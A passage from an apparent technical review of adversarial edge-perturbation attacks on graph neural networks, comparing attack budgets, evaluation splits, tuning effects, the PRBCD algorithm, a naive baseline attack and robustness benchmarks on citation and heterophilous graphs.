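| Cora | 79.9 | 59.1 | 60.8 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
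| Citeseer | 72.0 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |

When 25 per cent of the links can change, node limits raise accuracy by between 4 and 14 points, so part of the damage from large budgets comes from rewiring whole neighbourhoods. The limits matter much less at small budgets. With 5 per cent of the links changed on Cora-ML, the GCN scored 66.0 per cent with node limits and 66.2 without, about 16 points below its accuracy on the clean graph. Unreasonable budgets therefore don't fully explain the GCN's weakness. Adversarial training also still improves accuracy when node limits apply. At 25 per cent with these limits, GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD scored 74.4 per cent on Cora-ML, compared with 48.5 for the GCN.

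The attacks can fall well short of the greatest possible damage. On Cora-ML, the graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, scored 33.1 per cent under the 25 per cent attack without node limits (PRBCD), but only 27.1 per cent under the attack with them (LR-BCD). Every change allowed in LR-BCD is also allowed in PRBCD, so PRBCD failed to find changes that would have lowered the score by at least six more percentage points.

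Limiting changes to half the links doesn't guarantee an unchanged class either. In the synthetic graphs at $K=1$, one harmful change is enough to make the other class more probable for a typical node with one link to each class. A safer limit would depend on the classes of a node's neighbours, but in the standard task most of those labels are hidden. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose the limit, and leave the choice to experts on each application.

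Much recent work still limits attacks only by the number of edges changed. The attack in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) may add or delete up to a fixed number of edges anywhere in the graph. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also defines its budget as the number of edges an attacker may add or delete, even though it is about measuring the strength of such changes.

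*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines a total budget with a budget for each node. Its method checks whether any permitted change to the links or features could alter a node's prediction. If none can, the model counts as robust for that node. An over-robust prediction also meets this definition, unless the budgets exclude every graph in which the right answer has changed.

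## How splits, target nodes, tuning and graph size change the results

Two research groups can run the same attack with the same budget on the same citation network and report different results because they drew different training labels, picked different target papers, or tuned the attacked model more or less carefully. Some of these choices change the results more than many defences do.

### Rankings that depend on the split

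*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared GNNs on clean graphs. Until then, most designers had trained their models in their own way. For example, the GCN trained for at most 200 rounds, while GAT could train for up to 100,000 and stopped early only after 100 rounds without improvement. Shchur and colleagues trained and tuned all the models with one procedure, then tested them on the usual fixed split and on a random split of the same size. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MoNet is a GNN that, like GAT, learns how to weight neighbours.

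| Model | Cora, usual | Cora, second | Citeseer, usual | Citeseer, second | Pubmed, usual | Pubmed, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On the usual split, GAT is most accurate on Cora and Citeseer, and the GCN is most accurate on Pubmed. On the second split, the GCN is most accurate on Cora and Citeseer, and MoNet is most accurate on Pubmed. The GCN's accuracy on Pubmed also falls by 9.5 points, although only the choice of papers has changed.

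Averages over 100 random splits, each run with 20 sets of starting weights, explain the reversals. On Cora, GAT scored 81.8 per cent, the GCN 81.5 and MoNet 81.3, each with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The three models are about equally good on that graph, so their ranking on a single split is more or less luck. Across eight graphs, the plain GCN had the best average rank.

Most papers on attacks average over about five splits. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 points across splits, two papers that each draw their own five can report averages that differ by 1.5 points. Comparing models on the same splits removes part of this noise. Results under attack can vary far more than clean accuracy.

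### A re-evaluation with 453,000 runs

In 2026, Ngo and colleagues applied these lessons to attacks. They trained models 453,461 times, including 354,501 times for tuning. They tested seven targeted attacks on four undefended models and nine defended ones, using the three citation networks, the heterophilous graphs Squirrel and Chameleon, and ogbn-arxiv. On every graph except ogbn-arxiv, they used five random splits and repeated each test three times per split.

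Six of the seven attacks came from earlier work: Nettack, the projected-gradient attack, PRBCD, FGA, SGA and GOttack. FGA changes the edge with the largest gradient. SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack considers only nodes with certain positions in the graph's structure. The seventh attack is a new, deliberately simple baseline.

In the main tests, each of the six earlier attacks used a fixed surrogate, either a GCN or a GCN without its ReLU, regardless of the model it attacked. The baseline needs no surrogate. The score is the misclassification rate, the percentage of targets whose prediction becomes wrong. The attacked model classified every target correctly before the attack, so its clean accuracy has no direct effect on this score.

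Five splits are not always enough for a stable result. When Nettack poisoned the Pubmed graph by changing one edge, GIN, a GNN that adds up the features of each node's neighbours, misclassified 32.0 per cent of the target nodes, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points.

### Which nodes to attack

In 2018, Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets, some by margin and some at random. These probably included few well-connected papers, because most papers in a citation network have few links. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets: 10 nodes each with the most links, the fewest links, the highest margins and the lowest margins, and 10 chosen at random.

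Well-connected nodes were hard to attack. On the citation networks, poisoning attacks caused undefended models to misclassify only 5 to 28 per cent of them. Adding the two groups chosen by degree lowered the measured success of attacks by 9.8 percentage points on average, by 15.0 points on Pubmed and about 7 on each of the other two networks.

This seems to contradict Nettack's original results, in which targets with over 100 links were only slightly harder to attack than those with fewer than six. Most of the difference comes from the attack budgets. Nettack could make two more changes than the target had links, while Ngo and colleagues never allowed more than five changes. The next table gives the percentage of targets misclassified in each study. The 2018 figures are for Nettack poisoning a GCN. The 2026 figures are averages over Nettack, FGA and PRBCD, used for evasion against four undefended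 models on Cora.

| Links of the target | Changes allowed in 2018 | Misclassified, 2018 | Misclassified, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 99.7 | 75 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 to 12 | 99.1 | 44 |
| 11 to 15 | 13 to 17 | 98.6 (11 to 20 links) | 29 |
| 21 to 100 | 23 to 102 | 96.4 | not given |
| Over 100 | over 102 | 95.0 | not given |

The pattern is the same if a paper and its neighbours each get one equal vote on the paper's topic. When all the neighbours share its topic, five changes are enough to flip the result for a paper with three links, but a paper with 20 links would still have a lead of 16 votes. The 2018 attacker was allowed 22 changes for such a paper, which is just enough to flip the result.

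In both studies, therefore, each additional link makes a node harder to attack, but the studies differ in whether the attacker gets more changes to compensate. A fixed budget is more natural if every false link takes the attacker the same effort. But it is very generous for papers with few links. Five changes to a paper with one link are more than the three that Nettack's old rule allowed. Such changes may well alter the paper's correct label, so the budget partly explains the high error rates among poorly connected nodes. The low rates among well-connected nodes don't have this problem.

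Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the danger, especially for real networks in which nodes have many links. That is reasonable for homophilous graphs, but their results on Squirrel are an exception. Squirrel's nodes have more than 40 links on average, yet PRBCD made a GCN misclassify 69.9 per cent of targets by changing a single edge. Models often have low accuracy on Squirrel, and their margins may be so small that even a minor change to a large neighbourhood alters the prediction.

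The researchers chose the mix of papers in both sets of targets instead of sampling at random, so neither average rate estimates what share of a network an attacker could affect. Separate results for each number of links are more informative.

### Tuning the attacked model

A company that uses a GNN would try several settings and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Many papers on attacks use fixed settings instead. Ngo and colleagues tuned the surrogates and the attacked models separately for each split, always on clean data. For the GCN, they tried 2,187 combinations of settings per split. These settings included the number of layers, the learning rate, and whether to take the sum, mean or maximum over neighbours. Some of their tuned GCNs may therefore differ considerably from Kipf and Welling's model.

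Tuning changed the success of attacks by 5.2 percentage points on average, with individual comparisons ranging from −16.4 to +19.1 points. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder to attack on Pubmed, especially GraphSAGE. There is no reason to expect a consistent direction, because models are tuned for validation accuracy on a clean graph, which doesn't measure robustness.

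An average shift of five points is larger than the lead many attacks have over their rivals, so it can change their ranking. The simple baseline lost an average of 9.2 points when the GIN and GraphSAGE models it attacked were tuned instead of untuned, and it fell 2.7 places in the ranking of seven attacks.

The tuning wasn't equally thorough for all defences. The search space for GRAND, the defence that deletes the words of random papers during training, had 4,374 combinations of settings, compared with 48 for GNNGuard and only six for GCN-Jaccard. Ngo and colleagues took the ranges from the original papers, which is sensible, but a defence's rank may still partly reflect how many settings its designers listed.

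### The naive attack

The baseline of Ngo and colleagues, called L¹D-RND, uses no labels, gradients or surrogate. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or delete an edge:

1. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most links.
2. To delete one, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. It adds up the feature values of each neighbour and the nodes around it, and removes the link to the neighbour with the highest total.

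This attack takes 0.2 seconds on Cora for 50 targets with one change each, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PRBCD. It ranked last against undefended models on citation networks, but against defended models it caused the most errors of all seven attacks in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests.

Much of this success came against GRAND, where the attack was the strongest in 26 of 30 tests. With one change on Cora, it made GRAND misclassify 34.1 per cent of target nodes, while no other attack exceeded 14.4 per cent. With five changes, it reached 72.0 per cent, compared with 51.7 per cent for Nettack.

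Ngo and colleagues hypothesise that linking a target to a very well-connected node disturbs the mixing of features, and that defences designed for more elaborate attacks may miss such changes. They did find that a version that only adds edges often does better than the full baseline.

These results also affect how to rank the defences. A defence is only as robust as its result against the most harmful attack, but Ngo and colleagues call GRAND the second-best defence on citation networks by its average over all attacks. The table shows both measures, as the percentage of targets misclassified, for evasion with a single change.

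| Model | Cora, average | Cora, worst | Citeseer, average | Citeseer, worst | Pubmed, average | Pubmed, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.7 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 34.1 | 20.5 | 45.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 |

GRAND is clearly more robust than a GCN on all three networks when results are averaged across attacks, but its worst result is no better than the GCN's on Cora and clearly worse on Citeseer. The average hid the effect of one strong attack because the other six were weak. GNNGuard stays far ahead by both measures, so its apparent strength doesn't depend on averaging.

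### Heterophilous graphs and a perfect score

Nettack ranks much lower on Squirrel and Chameleon than on the citation networks, and the drop is even larger in Ngo and colleagues' detailed results than in their main discussion. The main discussion has its average rank on undefended models falling from 1.64 to 5.48, but the detailed results for the two heterophilous graphs put it last, with average ranks between 6.8 and 7.0. On Squirrel, it caused errors on 1.9 per cent of a GCN's targets with one change and 2.1 per cent with five.

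Other attacks ranked better on the heterophilous graphs than on the citation networks. FGA's average rank improved from 3.10 to 1.92, and the naive baseline's from 6.27 to 2.33. Ngo and colleagues don't explain why Nettack did so much worse. Its simplified surrogate is a plausible cause, because a GCN without its ReLU may approximate a tuned model poorly when linked nodes mostly differ in class. Withstanding only Nettack on Squirrel is very weak evidence that a defence is robust.

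GNNGuard's result on Chameleon is even less informative. No evasion or poisoning attack caused any errors at any budget, because GNNGuard's similarity filter deleted every edge in the graph. The resulting network ignores edges, so changing them cannot alter its predictions.

The misclassification rate counts only predictions that change from right to wrong, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model was before the attack. A model that classified only a quarter of the nodes correctly would get a perfect score if none of its predictions changed. Ngo and colleagues recognise this problem and describe GNNGuard as fragile on heterophilous graphs.

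The same doubt applies to their broader finding that defences work better on heterophilous graphs. Averaged over the defended models, attacks turned between 16 and 23 per cent of targets into errors on these graphs, depending on the budget, compared with 20 to 41 per cent on citation networks. They suggest that heterophilous graphs are more resistant to attack, but GNNGuard's zeros lower the average without showing that the graphs themselves are resistant. RUNG, the best defence there, also reduces the influence of links between nodes with very different features. Only about 1.5 per cent of its targets became errors when an evasion attack made one change, so it is unclear how much RUNG still uses the links. Comparing each model's clean accuracy with that of a neural network that does not use links would help to show this.

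### Why GNNGuard looks strong here

GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation networks. Across the seven attacks, a single change made it misclassify 5.0 per cent of target nodes in evasion and 5.9 per cent in poisoning. But in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study of adaptive attacks, GNNGuard did no better than a plain GCN against attacks designed for it.

In the earlier study, GNNGuard also did best against poisoning made for a GCN, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks tailored to a particular defence's mechanism because they wanted to test a practical situation in which neither attacker nor defender knows the other's method.

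They ran PRBCD both directly against defended models and through a surrogate, and found only marginal differences. This is weaker evidence for GNNGuard than it seems, because a gradient attack gets no information about links below GNNGuard's cutoff unless the attacker switches the cutoff off during the search, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did.

The low error rates are useful evidence about attackers who know nothing about the defence, which is a realistic case. But a defender can't count on secrecy. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if its design is known. They argue that a general defence should keep part of its robustness when attackers have some knowledge of it. GNNGuard's method and code are public, and an attacker who merely suspects a similarity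 filter could already prefer similar papers. Ngo and colleagues' result therefore shows that GNNGuard stops attacks prepared for a GCN, but not that it is robust in the worst case.

### Memory that grows with the square of the graph

The existing edges of ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers, take up only 23 megabytes, but a gradient attack that is allowed to add edges needs far more memory. To compute how much adding a missing edge would help the attack, the program must include that edge in the calculation with a value of zero. It therefore needs an entry for every pair of nodes.

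Doubling the number of nodes quadruples the number of node pairs. The full matrix of pairs takes 115 gigabytes for ogbn-arxiv and would take 24 terabytes for ogbn-products, a network of 2.4 million products. An attack also has to keep intermediate results in memory. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) put the total memory for Pubmed at about 20 gigabytes, more than ten times the size of the matrix itself.

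Their solution, PRBCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), relies on the fact that the final attack will change only a few pairs. It looks at a small random selection of pairs, called a block, and keeps those that prove useful:

1. Draw $b$ pairs at random and give each a change of zero.
2. Compute the gradient for these $b$ pairs only, and adjust their fractional changes.
3. Reduce the changes, if necessary, until their total fits the budget, as in the projected-gradient attack.
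4. Keep the pairs with changes above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, replace the half with the smallest values.
5. Repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and refine the changes to those that remain.
6. Treat the final fractions as probabilities and draw the edges to change.

The extra memory grows with the block size $b$ instead of the square of the number of nodes, but most node pairs never enter a block. Ogbn-arxiv has 14 billion pairs, so 500 blocks of a million pairs each, with no pair repeated, would cover only 3.5 per cent of them.

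PRBCD searches only a random block of possible edges at a time, which is enough if many different links can do similar harm. On Cora ML, with 10 per cent of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy was 64.5 per cent under PRBCD and 66.2 per cent under the full projected-gradient attack. Block size matters more on larger graphs, though extra rounds can partly make up for a small block. On ogbn-arxiv, training and attacking a GCN took less than two minutes in total.

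Geisler and colleagues also replaced the usual training loss, which leads an attack to waste changes on nodes that are already wrong. They found this problem especially serious when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes. Their new loss for PRBCD is

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before the softmax and $y$ is the true class. The expression in brackets is the classification margin with its sign reversed. The slope of this function is 1 at a margin of zero but only 0.07 at a margin of 2 or −2, so the attack concentrates on nodes close to the boundary between right and wrong. On common datasets, their new losses could double the strength of an attack. A weak attack on a large graph may therefore be due to the choice of loss rather than to the graph.

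With these changes, the large graphs proved vulnerable. Altering about 2 per cent of the edges of ogbn-products lowered accuracy to below 60 per cent, roughly the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the edges.

### Three attacks within 120 hours

Ngo and colleagues limited each computation to 120 hours. On ogbn-arxiv, only PRBCD, SGA and their naive baseline finished, and only against two undefended models, a GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and the projected-gradient attack needed the full matrix, which didn't fit on graphics processors with 44 gigabytes of memory.

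Nettack and GOttack fitted in memory but were too slow. Nettack needed about six minutes to prepare each target and 15 more to choose one edge, or 17 hours for 50 targets with a budget of one edge change. If every further change takes as long as the first, running all five budgets would take about 210 hours. GOttack considers fewer edges and would need about 83 hours. These estimates are for one run, and Ngo and colleagues ran each attack three times. PRBCD handled 50 targets with one change each in about 11 minutes, and SGA did so in half a minute.

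The table gives the percentage of targets that each evasion attack made the models misclassify.

| Attack | GCN, one change | GCN, five changes | GraphSAGE, one change | GraphSAGE, five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |
| PRBCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| Naive baseline | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |

SGA clearly does best, and with five changes against GraphSAGE, even the naive baseline does better than PRBCD. Geisler and colleagues had found PRBCD stronger than SGA on the same graph. When they allowed changes equal to a quarter of each target's links, PRBCD misled a GCN on 92 per cent of targets, while SGA did so on 58 per cent.

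The most important difference is access to the model. Geisler and colleagues let PRBCD use the gradients of the model it was attacking, while SGA used its simplified surrogate. Ngo and colleagues gave both attacks a surrogate. PRBCD seems to lose much of its strength without access to the target model, whereas SGA was designed to work without it. The studies also differ in their budgets and choice of targets, so their percentages are not comparable. PRBCD is stronger than SGA for a researcher testing their own model, but may not be for someone without access to the model.

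The ogbn-arxiv results come from a single split, so they provide little evidence about sampling variation, and they provide none about defences. Some defences were hard to run even on Pubmed, where RUNG took more than an hour to train, compared with about two minutes on Cora. However, Geisler and colleagues tested a version of their Soft-Median defence on a graph with 111 million nodes. This version mixes features only once, using weights calculated in advance. When the attacker could change a quarter of a target's links, it reduced the attack's success rate from about 90 to 30 per cent.

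### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng and colleagues had proposed a different common test five years earlier. Their Graph Robustness Benchmark includes graphs of several sizes, splits of varying difficulty, and public rankings that researchers can update. It started with seven GNNs, twelve attacks and five defences, and it tests each attack against several defences and vice versa.

The rules describe a model that is already in use. The defender trains on trusted data without the test nodes, and the attacker acts only afterwards. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model or its defence, and can obtain a limited number of predictions from the model. In one scenario, the attacker changes a limited share of the edges, and in the other they add a limited number of new nodes, each with a limited number of links and features within a fixed range. Zheng and colleagues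 consider the second more realistic because creating an account is usually easier than changing someone else's.

This design avoids the main flaw of transductive evasion tests. Zheng and colleagues point to that flaw in a 2020 competition, where a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and so recognise the new ones as false.

Ngo and colleagues point out that the benchmark also leaves out targeted attacks and poisoning, and does not distinguish between homophilous and heterophilous graphs. Its rules exclude an attacker who knows the defence in advance, even though Zheng and colleagues themselves warn against relying on secrecy. They expect the variety of opponents to make up for this, since a method has to work against all of them to rank well. GRAND's results show that variety can help, because one unusual attack exposed a weakness that six others had not. But the collection can expose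 a weakness only if it includes an attack that exploits it, and it had none for GNNGuard's filter.
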